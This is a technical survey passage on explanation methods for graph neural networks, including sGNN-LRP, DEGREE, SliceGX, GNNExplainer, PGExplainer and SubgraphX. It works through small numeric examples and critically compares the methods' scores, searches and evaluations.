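$R_S$ excludes walks that cross the subgraph's boundary, which Xiong and colleagues see as a weakness. They think a model should predict nearly the same from an important subgraph as from the whole graph, and that its prediction should change drastically when that subgraph is removed. They argue that $R_S$ addresses only the first property. Removing the subgraph would also eliminate walks that are only partly inside it, and $R_S$ doesn't count those.

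Their generalised score counts every walk that touches $S$ at least once, but multiplies its relevance by a discount $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, for each position outside:

$$R_{S,\alpha} = \sum_{m \text{ touches } S} \alpha^{k(m)} R_m,$$

where $k(m)$ is the number of positions at which walk $m$ is outside $S$. For nodes 1 and 2 of the path, this comes to

$$R_{\{1,2\},\alpha} = 1.37 + 0.77\,\alpha + 0.57\,\alpha^2.$$

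Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the original score of 1.37. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the score is 1.90, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is 2.72, the total for all walks that touch the pair.

The computation takes two passes. The first multiplies relevance by $\alpha$ each time it reaches a node outside $S$, instead of dropping it. The resulting total wrongly includes walks that never touch $S$, each weighted by $\alpha^{L+1}$. The second pass computes the total relevance of those walks without this weight, and subtracting $\alpha^{L+1}$ times that result from the first total removes them.

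Xiong and colleagues tested different values of $\alpha$ by growing subgraphs one node at a time. On BA-2motif, they counted how often the first five nodes were exactly the planted motif. Values near 0 worked best. They attribute this to the randomness of everything outside the motif.

MUTAG and Graph-SST2 have no planted answer, so the evaluation used the adding and pruning tests of Schnake and colleagues, separately for positive and negative graphs. The best $\alpha$ was not always 0. A larger $\alpha$ sometimes helped in the adding test too, although one might expect it to help only in the pruning test, which is closer to the second property. With the best $\alpha$ for each method, sGNN-LRP beat GNNExplainer, a gradient map and Grad-CAM in six of eight comparisons.

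That result is probably optimistic, because choosing $\alpha$ by its score on a test and then reporting that score favours any method with an adjustable $\alpha$. GNNExplainer had the same advantage, since its boundary edges also received the weight $\alpha$, but the other two baselines score single nodes and have no boundary edges to adjust. Xiong and colleagues leave a procedure for choosing $\alpha$ to future work, though $\alpha = 0$ at least has a clear meaning in the meantime.

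### Three scores for the same two nodes

Schnake and colleagues' Symbolic XAI (SymbXAI) framework scores logical statements about which nodes a walk visits. Its score for the presence of $S$ counts every walk that touches at least one node of $S$, at full weight. Its score for the absence of $S$ counts the walks that touch no node of $S$. Combining "$S$ is present" with "everything else is absent" gives back the original subgraph relevance.

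Nodes 1 and 2 of the path therefore have three reasonable scores, and each answers a different question.

| Score | Walks it counts | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph relevance | Stay inside the pair | 1.37 | How much of the output comes from information that never left the pair? |
| Sum of node scores | Start inside the pair | 2.05 | How much comes from the pair's input features, wherever they travelled? |
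| SymbXAI presence | Touch the pair | 2.72 | How much passed through the pair at any stage? |

When a graph is split into separate subgraphs, only their node scores add up to the output. The subgraph relevances of {1, 2} and {3} sum to 1.62 because they leave out the walks that cross between the two subgraphs. The presence scores sum to 4.32 because they count those walks twice.

A chemist asking whether a nitro group is enough to account for the label should look at the score of 1.37, while the presence score of 2.72 measures how much of the prediction depended on the group in any way. But a presence score can be large just because the subgraph contains a central atom, which most walks through a small molecule will eventually touch in a deep network.

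Schnake and colleagues give evidence that the difference matters in practice. They applied both scores to BERT, a language model that works like a graph network in which every word is connected to every other. In one dataset, people had rated the sentiment of phrases without seeing the rest of the sentence, and the score for walks inside a phrase matched these ratings better than the presence score did. In another dataset, people had read whole film reviews and marked the passages that supported each review's verdict, and the presence score matched these marks better. Agreement with human ratings measures plausibility, but these results fit the expectation that a score that ignores context should agree best with people who saw none.

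SymbXAI can also require a walk to visit two subgraphs. In the sentence "That was not bad", ordinary LRP gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". Walks that visited both words had high relevance, while those that visited only one had little. Schnake and colleagues also explained SchNet's energy predictions for a molecule in which a hydrogen atom moves from one oxygen atom to another. The relevance of walks that visited both the hydrogen and a given oxygen closely followed a standard physical formula for the energy between two atoms. The presence score of the oxygen alone showed no linear relationship with the energy given by this formula.

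The number of node sets doubles with every additional node, so listing the relevance of each set soon becomes impossible. When Schnake and colleagues searched automatically for the statements that best summarise a prediction, they considered only sets of up to four features. But many individual statements can be scored with only a few passes of sGNN-LRP. For example, the presence score of $S$ is the output minus the relevance of everything outside $S$, which is $2.97 - 0.25 = 2.72$ for the pair.

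### Every score as a sum over a set of walks

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) gives these scores a common definition. It treats relevance like a probability that can be negative. The set of all walks has relevance 1, the empty set has relevance 0, and when sets have no walks in common, the relevance of their union is the sum of their relevances. A walk here goes from neuron to neuron, so the definition applies to any layered network.

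The scores then differ only in the layers at which they restrict the walks. Subgraph relevance includes only walks that are in $S$ at every layer. The sum of node scores includes all walks that are in $S$ at the input. The presence score is 1 minus the relevance of walks that are outside $S$ at every layer. For the pair on the path, the normalised scores are 0.46, 0.69 and 0.92, respectively.

Xiong and colleagues prove that one backward rule covers every such restriction. The rule sums over only the allowed neurons at a restricted layer, and over all neurons at any other layer. A user could, for example, score the walks that start at a nitro group and end at a carbon ring. Normalised scores are easier to compare across layers, but they don't show the size of the output, so a narrow decision and a confident one can look the same. The framework requires the shares that each neuron passes back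 to have a positive sum before normalisation.

The paper considers an alternative in which each walk divides its relevance equally among its neurons. The shares add up to the total relevance however the network is divided into groups of neurons. On the path, nodes 1 and 2 would get 2.08 of the 2.97. But in a preliminary comparison on one image, this score barely changed with the choice of neurons, probably because it includes shares from walks that are only partly inside the set. The stricter score distinguished the sets better.

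### All three scores describe the run on the whole graph

If the network received only nodes 1 and 2, it would output 2.00 rather than 1.37, because removing node 3 changes the weights in $\Lambda$. With the old weights, it would output exactly 1.37, but only because no neuron in this network switches on or off.

In a trained network, the neurons can cause a much larger discrepancy. In the earlier example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ requires both a nitrogen and an oxygen atom. The subgraph that contains only the nitrogen has a relevance of 0.5, but the network would output 0 for it. The 0.5 is a share of the full graph's output, which is positive only because the oxygen is also present.

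The same applies to the other two scores. All three use neuron values from the run on the whole graph, and the denominators in sGNN-LRP include contributions from nodes outside $S$. Schnake and colleagues consider it fairly accurate, statistically, to assume that a walk's relevance depends only on the features it visits, but they acknowledge that this need not hold when the network is non-linear. They offer some support from a classifier of facial expressions, where the relevance of walks that avoided the mouth correlated with the model's output after they digitally painted over the mouth.

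The 2026 paper measures how well such scores predict the effects of changing a network. Xiong and colleagues removed sets of neurons from different layers, separately and together, to isolate the part of the output that depended on all the sets at once. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between this effect and the relevance was 0.95 for pairs of layers but 0.45 for three layers. Adding up ordinary LRP scores gave correlations of 0.46 and 0.01. None of these experiments used a graph network, but subgraph relevance restricts every layer at once, so its predictions may also become less accurate in deeper networks, where sGNN-LRP saves the most time.

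## Tracking a subgraph's share forward through the layers

sGNN-LRP starts at the output and passes relevance back. It is also possible to start with the input features of a chosen set of nodes and follow their share of every activation forward. In 2022, Feng, Liu and colleagues, in *DEGREE*, introduced a method of this kind for graph networks.

### Splitting every activation in two

The user picks a set of nodes $S$. DEGREE writes the features in every layer as the sum of a target part $H_S$, which comes from $S$, and a background part $H_B$, which comes from all other nodes. At the input, $H_S$ contains the features of the nodes in $S$ and zeros elsewhere, and $H_B$ contains the rest.

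Until the bias and the ReLU, a GCN layer is linear, so each part can pass through it separately:

$$Z_S = \Lambda H_S^{(l)} W^{(l)}, \qquad Z_B = \Lambda H_B^{(l)} W^{(l)}.$$

The bias $b$ belongs to neither part. DEGREE divides it in proportion to their absolute sizes:

$$Z'_S = Z_S + b\,\frac{|Z_S|}{|Z_S| + |Z_B|}, \qquad Z'_B = Z_B + b\,\frac{|Z_B|}{|Z_S| + |Z_B|}.$$

At the ReLU, DEGREE computes the target part as if it were alone and assigns whatever remains of the neuron's output to the background:

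$$H_S^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Z'_S), \qquad H_B^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Z'_S + Z'_B) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Z'_S).$$

Feng and colleagues' graph classifiers use a maximum readout. For each feature, DEGREE finds the node with the largest total value and keeps that node's two parts. A sum or mean readout could add up or average each part separately. The ordinary layers after the readout follow the same rules without $\Lambda$. The score of $S$ is the target part of the output.

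The table follows nodes 1 and 2 of the three-node path.

| Part | Layer | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target | First | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Target | Final | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Background | Input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Background | First | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Background | Final | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

With the sum readout, the pair's score is 2.05, the same as the sum of its LRP node scores. With a maximum readout, node 2 has the largest final value, so the pair gets 0.78 of the 1.12 and node 3 gets 0.34, whereas splitting only the readout gave node 3 nothing.

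DEGREE is closer to methods that alter the input than Feng and colleagues' description suggests. They present it as an alternative to such methods, which can create unnatural graphs. Without biases, however, the target part follows the same equations as an ordinary run in which the features of all nodes outside $S$ are set to zero and $\Lambda$ stays the same. With a sum or mean readout, DEGREE's score then equals the output of that run. Only the biases and the maximum readout can make the two differ.

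DEGREE takes its bias and ReLU rules from *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, by Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), which studied image and text networks. They compared the target part with an ordinary run on an image that was blank outside the chosen patch. The two sets of activations were similar in early layers and diverged in later ones.

### Why the ReLU split is a convention

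Suppose the target part of a neuron's input is 3 and the background part is −2. The neuron outputs 1, which can be divided between the two parts in several ways. If the background part were −4 instead, the neuron would output 0, which also has to be divided.

| Rule | Target and background, for 3 − 2 | Target and background, for 3 − 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Target first (DEGREE) | 3 and −2 | 3 and −3 |
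| Background first | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average of both orders | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −1.5 |
| Recorded on/off state | 3 and −2 | 0 and 0 |

Under every rule, the parts add up to the neuron's output, so we can't use that requirement to choose between the rules. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced this kind of splitting for LSTMs, a type of text network, in *Beyond Word Importance*. They saw no natural order for the parts, so they averaged over all orders. The last rule comes from *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* by Park, Park and colleagues (2025), who separate the contributions of camera and radar in driving systems. They record which neurons are active in a normal run, keep those states fixed while each sensor's data passes through, and track the biases as a third part.

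Singh and colleagues switched to the target-first rule, and began dividing the biases, because an earlier version worked poorly on deep image networks. This practical reason doesn't make 3 the target's true contribution. In the right-hand column, the rule even passes on a target part of 3 from a neuron that was switched off.

The choice also affects which interactions appear. Feng and colleagues say that DEGREE can find non-linear relationships because its scores are not additive. If two atoms contribute 3 and −2 to the neuron, DEGREE scores them 3 and 0 separately but 1 together, which looks like an interaction. With recorded states, the scores are 3 and −2, which add up to 1, so no interaction appears.

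DEGREE can also miss a real interaction. In the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, whose output is positive only when both a nitrogen and an oxygen atom are present, DEGREE divides the bias equally and scores each atom 0.5 and the pair 1. It gives the same scores for the network $0.5x + 0.5y$, where each atom contributes independently.

### Merging nodes into a subgraph

DEGREE builds subgraphs by merging nodes, starting from single ones. To decide what to merge, it uses a score that compares a set with its surroundings:

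$$\phi(S) = \mathbb{E}_C\left[f_D(S \cup C) - f_D(C)\right].$$

Here $f_D$ is the score from the forward split, and $C$ is a random context, a set of nodes that a random walk collects within $L$ steps of $S$. The merging then works as follows:

1. Compute $\phi$ for every node and start subgraphs from the nodes that stand out.
2. For each neighbour $v$ of a subgraph $B$, compute its influence $s(v) = \phi(B \cup \{v\}) - \phi(B)$.
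3. Rank the neighbours by how far their influence is from the average, $r(v) = |s(v) - \bar s|$.
4. Add every neighbour whose $r(v)$ is at least 0.6 times the largest, joining subgraphs that meet.
5. Repeat until all nodes are in one subgraph or a limit on the number of steps is reached.

DEGREE produces a hierarchy of growing subgraphs, from which the user still has to choose one. Ranking neighbours by how far their influence is from the average lets DEGREE include parts that count against the prediction, but it can also make DEGREE skip a neighbour with more influence than one it adds. If three neighbours have influences of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the distances are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. DEGREE adds the neighbours with 0.8 and 0.1 and skips the one with 0.3.

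### Results on molecules and sentences

Feng and colleagues tested DEGREE on the 4,337 molecules of Mutagenicity, using a three-layer GCN that classified 77% of the test molecules correctly. They treated the N–H and N–O bonds in mutagenic molecules as the correct explanation. An AUC of 1 means that a method ranks all these bonds above the others, while random ranking would average 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Seconds per explanation |
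|---|---|---|
| DEGREE | 0.875 | 0.83 |
| PGExplainer | 0.836 | 0.012, after 504 of training |
| Gradient | 0.787 | not given |
| GNNExplainer | 0.742 | 0.43 |

DEGREE was the most accurate but took about twice as long as GNNExplainer. DEGREE needs no training, but PGExplainer still takes less time in total if there are more than about 600 molecules to explain.

The AUC measures plausibility, and DEGREE's merging results suggest that the answer key is incomplete. In one molecule, the NO₂ group alone was moderately positive and the carbon ring was negative, but together they were strongly positive. Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern, yet the answer key counts the ring's bonds as wrong. This also makes it hard to interpret a comparison in which SubgraphX selected only carbon rings while DEGREE found the N–H or N–O bonds.

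Feng and colleagues also measured how often the network gives the selected subgraph the same label as the whole graph. For this test, they changed the merging so that it added only nodes that raised the score. They describe DEGREE as competitive with GNN-LRP and SubgraphX on Mutagenicity and Graph-SST2, and faster.

The cleanest evidence comes from a simpler task. In half of the molecules, one random node had a special feature value, all other nodes contained noise, and a GCN was trained to detect whether a special node was present. The network was right every time, so it must have used that node, and DEGREE always located it. But the task doesn't test the merging, because it involves no interaction between nodes.

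### SliceGX: a subgraph for each layer

DEGREE explains the final output, while *SliceGX* (ACM Web Conference, 2026) searches for a subgraph that explains the network's answer at each layer. It cuts the network into slices. Slice $l$ consists of the first $l$ layers followed directly by the original final classifier, without retraining, so all layers must have the same number of features.

The paper develops the method for node labels. An explanation of a target node's label at layer $l$ is a connected subgraph that meets one of two conditions:

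- From the subgraph alone, both the full network and the slice give the original label.
- When the subgraph's edges are deleted, both give a different label.

In both cases, the slice must also make the same prediction as the full network on the intact graph. This prevents explaining a slice that behaves differently from the network, but it rules out some of the most interesting cases. In the paper's main example, a GCN classifies a fraudulent review as "benign", although the slices for its first two layers correctly predict "fraud". Under the definition, those layers have no valid explanation of "benign". The subgraphs the paper presents for them presumably explain the prediction of "fraud".

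An explanation contains up to $k$ explanatory nodes, which the method chooses for their score, and connector nodes, which lie on paths from these to the target. Connectors only relay information and add nothing to the score. For a set $V_s$ of explanatory nodes, the score is

$$F(V_s) = \beta\,\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in V_s} c(v)\right|}{|V|} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in V_s} r(v)\right|}{|V|}.$$

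Here $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the graph, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, balances influence against diversity. The set $c(v)$ contains the nodes within $l$ steps of $v$ whose layer-$l$ features depend strongly enough on $v$'s input features, as measured by derivatives. The set $r(v)$ contains the nodes within $l$ steps of $v$ whose layer-$l$ features differ enough from those of $v$. The paper includes diversity to avoid selecting many similar nodes.

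The influence term counts how many nodes $v$ affects, not how strongly $v$ affects the target. A node could therefore score well by affecting many other nodes without affecting the target. The algorithm uses the target's label only when it checks whether the subgraph is valid.

The algorithm adds explanatory nodes in pairs, each time choosing the pair that raises the score most, and then adds connectors. If the result fails the check, it swaps low-scoring nodes for others, and as a last resort it returns the target's whole $l$-step neighbourhood.

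The paper states that this achieves at least half of the best possible score. However, the proof uses a modified objective that adds up the sizes of the sets $c(v)$ instead of counting their union, and it doesn't show that the bound holds for the original objective. The bound also doesn't cover the swaps.

In tests with three-layer GCNs, SliceGX had the best results on both fidelity measures for all six datasets. On Cora, a network of 2,708 research papers, deleting its explanation lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.64 for FlowX, the next best. Keeping only the explanation lowered it by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for SubgraphX. On Amazon, a network of about 1.6 million products, SliceGX did much worse, with drops of 0.17 and 0.45. In the paper's tests, SliceGX ran 6 to 55 times faster than its competitors.

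The limit on explanatory nodes was a generous 5% of the whole graph, or 135 nodes on Cora and 43 on Tree-Cycles, a binary tree with six-node cycles attached. In a binary tree, no node has more than 21 others within three steps, so many explanations on Tree-Cycles could have included the target's entire neighbourhood. This may be why keeping only the explanation had an average effect of exactly 0 there.

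### What slices would require for whole graphs

To slice a graph classifier, one would apply the readout and the final classifier to the features of layer $l$:

$$s_c^{(l)} = w_c \cdot \mathrm{readout}\left(H^{(l)}\right) + b_c.$$

The classifier learned its weights from the final layer's features, so it may not work well on earlier layers, even if they have the same number of features. Retraining it for each layer would show what information the features contain, which may differ from what the network uses. A network trained from the start with a readout and classifier at every layer would avoid this problem.

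The choice of readout also matters when the slice receives only the selected subgraph. A sum over fewer nodes is usually smaller, so the label could change just because the subgraph is small, a problem that a mean doesn't have. A maximum may come from different nodes in each layer, so the explanation could shift from one part of the graph to another.

The search would change more, because graph classification has no target node. Every node feeds the readout directly, so connectors would be unnecessary, and early layers would have as many candidate nodes as late ones. As a last resort, the search would return the whole graph. Influence would have to be measured on the readout instead of on other nodes. On the path with a sum readout, the derivatives for the three nodes are 0.91, 1.15 and 0.91 after one layer and 0.92, 1.12 and 0.92 after two.

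Even with these changes, there may be little to explain in early slices. After one layer, each node has information only from its neighbours, which is probably too little to tell a five-node house from a five-node cycle. If a slice gives the wrong label, SliceGX's definition allows no explanation at that layer.

### Forward and backward tracking compared

DEGREE gives the pair on the path a score of 2.05 and sGNN-LRP gives it 1.37. They differ because DEGREE keeps the target part at node 3, not because they work in opposite directions. If DEGREE discarded that part after every layer, the pair's final features would be 0.76 and 0.62, which add up to 1.37. Ordinary LRP works backward, like sGNN-LRP, but gives the pair 2.05. With recorded ReLU states and no biases, forward tracking always gives a set the sum of its nodes' scores under the basic LRP rule. In a trained network, the methods also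 differ in how they treat negative contributions.

In DEGREE, each neuron's target and background parts add up to its activation. LRP instead conserves the output score, except for what biases absorb. sGNN-LRP deliberately breaks this conservation by dropping relevance that leaves $S$.

When the subgraph changes, LRP and DEGREE can both reuse the activations from the original run, but each needs a new pass. LRP takes much less computation for single nodes, because one backward pass scores all of them, while DEGREE needs one forward pass per node. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) makes the same comparison for text networks. The computation needed to score every word grows linearly with the length of the text for LRP, and quadratically for Murdoch and colleagues' forward method. DEGREE's merging takes even more computation, because computing $\phi$ requires two scores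 for every random context.

Both methods can inspect a middle layer, but neither shows both where a node's value came from and how it affects the output. After the first layer of the path, DEGREE shows that the pair supplied 0.74 of node 2's value of 1.15, but not how much of this will affect the output. At the same point, sGNN-LRP gives node 2 a relevance of 0.85. Xiong and colleagues prove that this is the total relevance of the walks that pass through node 2 in that layer and stay in $S$ from there on, wherever they started, so it shows the effect on the output but not the source.

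*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) calculates an edge's contribution in one layer of a linear network by multiplying the value that reaches the edge from the layer below, the edge's weight, and the derivative of the output with respect to the node the edge feeds. For the edge from node 1 to node 2 in the first layer of the path, this is $1 \times 0.41 \times 1.15 = 0.47$.

Forward tracking can also start in a middle layer. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) does this in language models, where the target can be any set of activations. In a graph network, a user could take a ring's features after the second layer as the target and measure how much of the final score comes from them.

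## Searching for the subgraph to report

A score for one subgraph doesn't tell us which subgraphs to score. Yuan and colleagues, who developed SubgraphX, state the choice as an optimisation problem:

$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \text{ connected},\; |S| \le N} \mathrm{Score}(f, G, S).$$

Here $f$ is the trained network, $G$ is the input graph and $N$ is the largest number of nodes the user will accept. Without this limit, the whole graph would often score highest. Most graphs have too many connected subgraphs to score them all, so practical methods score only some. A poor explanation can therefore come from a poor scoring function or from a search that missed the highest-scoring subgraph.

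A triangle with nodes a, b and c shows the difficulty. Suppose c contributes 1 to the output by itself, while a and b contribute 5 together and nothing separately. Then {c} scores 1, {a} and {b} score 0, {a, b} scores 5, the other two pairs each score 1, and the triangle scores 6. If $N$ is 2, the right answer is {a, b}.

### Growing a subgraph one node at a time

A greedy search starts with the best single node and keeps adding whichever node gives the highest score. On the triangle it picks c. Adding a or b then leaves the score at 1, so the search misses the pair of a and b, which scores 5. Subgraph relevance gives these scores if the walks between a and b have a total relevance of 5, the walk that stays at c has a relevance of 1, and all other walks have a relevance of 0.

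Xiong and colleagues use a greedy search with sGNN-LRP because finding the best order for all the nodes is infeasible. They don't require the selected nodes to be connected. In a BA-2motif graph with 25 nodes, choosing the first five means computing 25 + 24 + 23 + 22 + 21 = 115 scores, which takes about half a second at roughly 4.2 milliseconds each. Scoring all 53,130 sets of five nodes would take under four minutes, so on this dataset it would be easy to check how often the greedy search misses the best set.

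Removing nodes instead of adding them finds {a, b} in the triangle. Deleting c lowers the score from 6 to 5, while deleting a or b lowers it to 1, so c goes first. But if $N$ is 1, the search must then delete a or b and ends at 0, although c alone scores 1. DEGREE's merging starts from single nodes, as adding does, but it scores them in random surroundings, so node a gets some credit whenever b is nearby.

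### Learning a mask over the edges

GNNExplainer adjusts all edges at once. Ying and colleagues define the best subgraph $G_S$ as the one with the highest mutual information with the predicted label $Y$. Leaving out the node features, which the method can also select, the objective is

$$\max_{G_S} \; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the network's prediction of the label. $H(Y)$ is fixed for a trained network, so the best subgraph is the one that makes the prediction least uncertain.

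Taken literally, this objective has a flaw, because a network can be certain of the wrong label. If a subgraph gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.20. If another gives it a probability of 0.01, the entropy is 0.06, and the second subgraph would count as the better explanation of "mutagenic". The version of GNNExplainer that names a class avoids this by maximising the probability of the label $y$ directly:

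$$\min_M \; -\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X\big).$$

$M$ contains one trainable number per edge, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each into a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, with one penalty on their sum and another on weights far from both 0 and 1.

Ying and colleagues justify the fractional weights by treating each one as the probability that an edge exists. Ideally, GNNExplainer would average the entropy over many random graphs. It instead evaluates a single averaged graph, which gives a valid bound only if the entropy is a convex function of the graph. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate this assumption, but report that the optimisation often finds good explanations.

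A mask can solve the triangle example, but only from a suitable starting point. For simplicity, we can weight the nodes instead of the edges, so that the output is $5w_aw_b + w_c$, and subtract a penalty of 2 per unit of weight. If every weight starts at 0.5, raising $w_a$ or $w_b$ initially increases the output by 2.5 per unit, which exceeds the penalty, so both weights rise to 1. Raising $w_c$ increases the output by only 1 per unit, so $w_c$ falls to 0. If every weight starts at 0.3, raising $w_a$ or $w_b$ initially increases the output by only 1.5 per unit, and all three weights fall to 0.

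To get a subgraph, the user keeps the edges whose weights are above some threshold, which produces a graph that the optimisation never evaluated. Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" when the weights of three particular edges add up to at least 1, and the mask gives each of them 0.4. The masked graph keeps its label, with a total of 1.2, but a threshold of 0.5 deletes all three edges and the label changes. The penalty on intermediate values makes such cases rarer. Xiong and colleagues mention a related problem called "introduced evidence", in which the fractional weights affect the prediction in ways that no real molecule could. The edges left after thresholding may also be disconnected.

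PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, also maximises mutual information, but it trains one neural network to produce masks for many graphs. For each edge, this network takes the features that the classifier computed for the edge's two nodes and outputs the probability that the edge is important. During training it samples masks with values close to 0 or 1, which reduces the gap between the mask and the final subgraph. Once trained, PGExplainer can explain new graphs without retraining (*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2026). Yuan and colleagues measured 362 seconds of training and then 0.02 seconds per graph, compared with 16.2 seconds per graph for GNNExplainer. At those speeds, PGExplainer takes less time in total when there are at least 23 graphs to explain.

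PGExplainer's results vary widely between studies. On BA-2motif, it scored 0.926 in Yu and Gao's tests, but *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.498, no better than guessing. The same paper reports an AUC of 0.002 on another synthetic dataset, so PGExplainer must have ranked nearly every motif edge below nearly every other edge. A ranking so much worse than random suggests that PGExplainer found the motifs but gave their edges low scores instead of high ones.

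### What edge gradients reveal about masks

A much simpler calculation can sometimes predict the mask that GNNExplainer learns. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* proves this first for a node classifier with two classes, a single linear layer, no biases and no penalties. The output is then a sum with one term per neighbour, and the probability of the label rises with the sum. The best mask therefore keeps the edges with positive terms and drops those with negative terms. If three edges contribute 3, 0.1 and −2, their weights are 1, 1 and 0, so the first two look equally important.

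For deeper networks, the paper proves a weaker result about one edge at a time. The best weight for an edge is 1 if the derivative of the output with respect to that weight is positive at every value from 0 to 1, and 0 if the derivative is negative throughout.

One test used a one-layer network that compared how many red and blue neighbours a node had. A mask that kept only the edges with positive gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with GNNExplainer's mask. The size penalty also pushed irrelevant edges to 0, so GNNExplainer gave them the same weight as edges that counted against the prediction. Running GNNExplainer again with the other class as the target recovered the negative evidence. In a four-layer network trained on simulated infections, the similarity between the two masks fell to 0.847.

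These tests all concern node labels. For graph labels, almost every edge's derivative changed sign somewhere between weights of 1 and 0 on MUTAG, Graph-SST2 and a protein dataset, so the second result rarely applies. The learned masks still resembled the positive-gradient masks. A possible but unproven explanation is that the penalties push weights to the extremes, where the sign at full weight may decide the outcome.

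The sign of a gradient isn't enough to select a small subgraph. On the triangle with all weights at 1, the derivatives for a, b and c are 5, 5 and 1. All three are positive, so only the size penalty can exclude c.

### Shapley values and tree search

Yuan and colleagues object to scoring a subgraph by the network's output for it alone, since this ignores how it interacts with the rest of the graph. SubgraphX uses the Shapley value instead. For a set of players $P$ and a score $v$, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

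$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. In the triangle, node a adds 5 if b has already joined, which happens in three of the six orders, and otherwise adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 2.5. The same holds for b. Node c always adds 1, so its value is 1. The three values add up to 6, the score of the whole triangle.

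SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player and each node outside it as a separate player. For {a, c}, the only other player is b. {a, c} adds 1 if it joins first and 6 if it joins after b, so its value is the average, 3.5.

| Subgraph | Score alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| {a} or {b} | 0 | 2.5 |
| {c} | 1 | 1 |
| {a, b} | 5 | 5 |
| {a, c} or {b, c} | 1 | 3.5 |

With Shapley values, even a greedy search would start with a or b and then find {a, b}, so the original failure came as much from the score as from the search. But {a, c} has a Shapley value of 3.5 although it scores only 1 alone, because its value includes half the credit for the joint effect of a and b. A high Shapley value therefore doesn't show that a subgraph is enough to produce the label.

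SubgraphX looks for the best subgraph with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a tree of choices and returns more often to the branches that have done well:

1. Start with the whole graph and list up to 12 nodes that could be removed, in order of degree.
2. For each of these nodes, form the subgraph that remains without it. If the graph falls apart, keep only the largest piece.
3. Estimate the Shapley value $R$ of each remaining subgraph, and make the removal with the highest value of
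$$Q + \lambda R\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C_k}}{1 + C}.$$
4. Repeat until at most $N$ nodes are left, then use the final subgraph's score to update $Q$ and $C$ for every removal along the way.
5. After 20 such runs, report the final subgraph with the highest score.

$Q$ is the average final score of the earlier runs that made the same removal, $C$ is the number of those runs, and the sum covers all removals available at that point. The constant $\lambda$, which was 5 or 10 in the experiments, controls how readily the search tries removals it has rarely made. With 20 runs, the last step compares at most 20 subgraphs.

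Most of the computation goes into the Shapley values. Each estimate takes 100 random samples of the surrounding nodes and runs the network twice per sample, so comparing 12 removals can take 2,400 runs. Nodes absent from a sample keep their edges but have their features set to zero, because graph networks are very sensitive to changes in structure. Bui and colleagues counted about 255,000 network runs for SubgraphX on Graph-SST2. A ten-word text, about the average length in that dataset, has only 1,024 subsets of its words, so running the network once on each and storing the results would give every Shapley value exactly. This is infeasible for a molecule with 30 atoms.

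Yuan and colleagues timed the methods on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. Fidelity here is how much the predicted probability falls when the explanation is removed.

| Method | Seconds per graph | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| SubgraphX, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

Computing the Shapley values without sampling took more than ten hours. The first two rows differ in whether the samples include only nodes within $L$ steps of the candidate. SubgraphX ran 11 times faster with this restriction, but nearly all of the difference came from using 100 samples per estimate instead of 1,000. Yuan and colleagues attribute the speedup to the restriction.

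The order of removals also affects both fidelity and running time. Considering low-degree nodes first gave a fidelity of 0.66 in 107 seconds, while considering high-degree nodes first gave 0.61 in 22 seconds. Removing a hub shrinks the graph quickly because it cuts off whole branches, but the best subgraph may be in one of those branches.

### Units fixed before the search

Searching is much easier when the nodes are already grouped into meaningful units. MotifExplainer groups them into rings and chemical fragments. *GRAPHSHAP* (2022) computes Shapley values for any list of motifs the user supplies, by masking motifs instead of single nodes. If the list for the triangle contains {a, b} and {c}, their values are 5 and 1 and the answer is obvious. With {a, c} and {b} instead, the values are 3.5 and 2.5, and a search over these motifs cannot separate a from c.

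Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, derive the units from the graph's shape. Their method, SeeExplainer, has four steps:

1. In a graph with $n$ nodes, choose the $\sqrt n$ nodes with the highest degrees as centres and assign every other node to a centre by a breadth-first search.
2. Try to divide each group in two. Accept the division if the two halves' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the ratio of the undivided group, and continue with the halves.
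3. Delete each group, and each edge between groups, and record how far the output falls.
4. Report every group or edge whose deletion lowers the output by more than the average for deleting a single edge.

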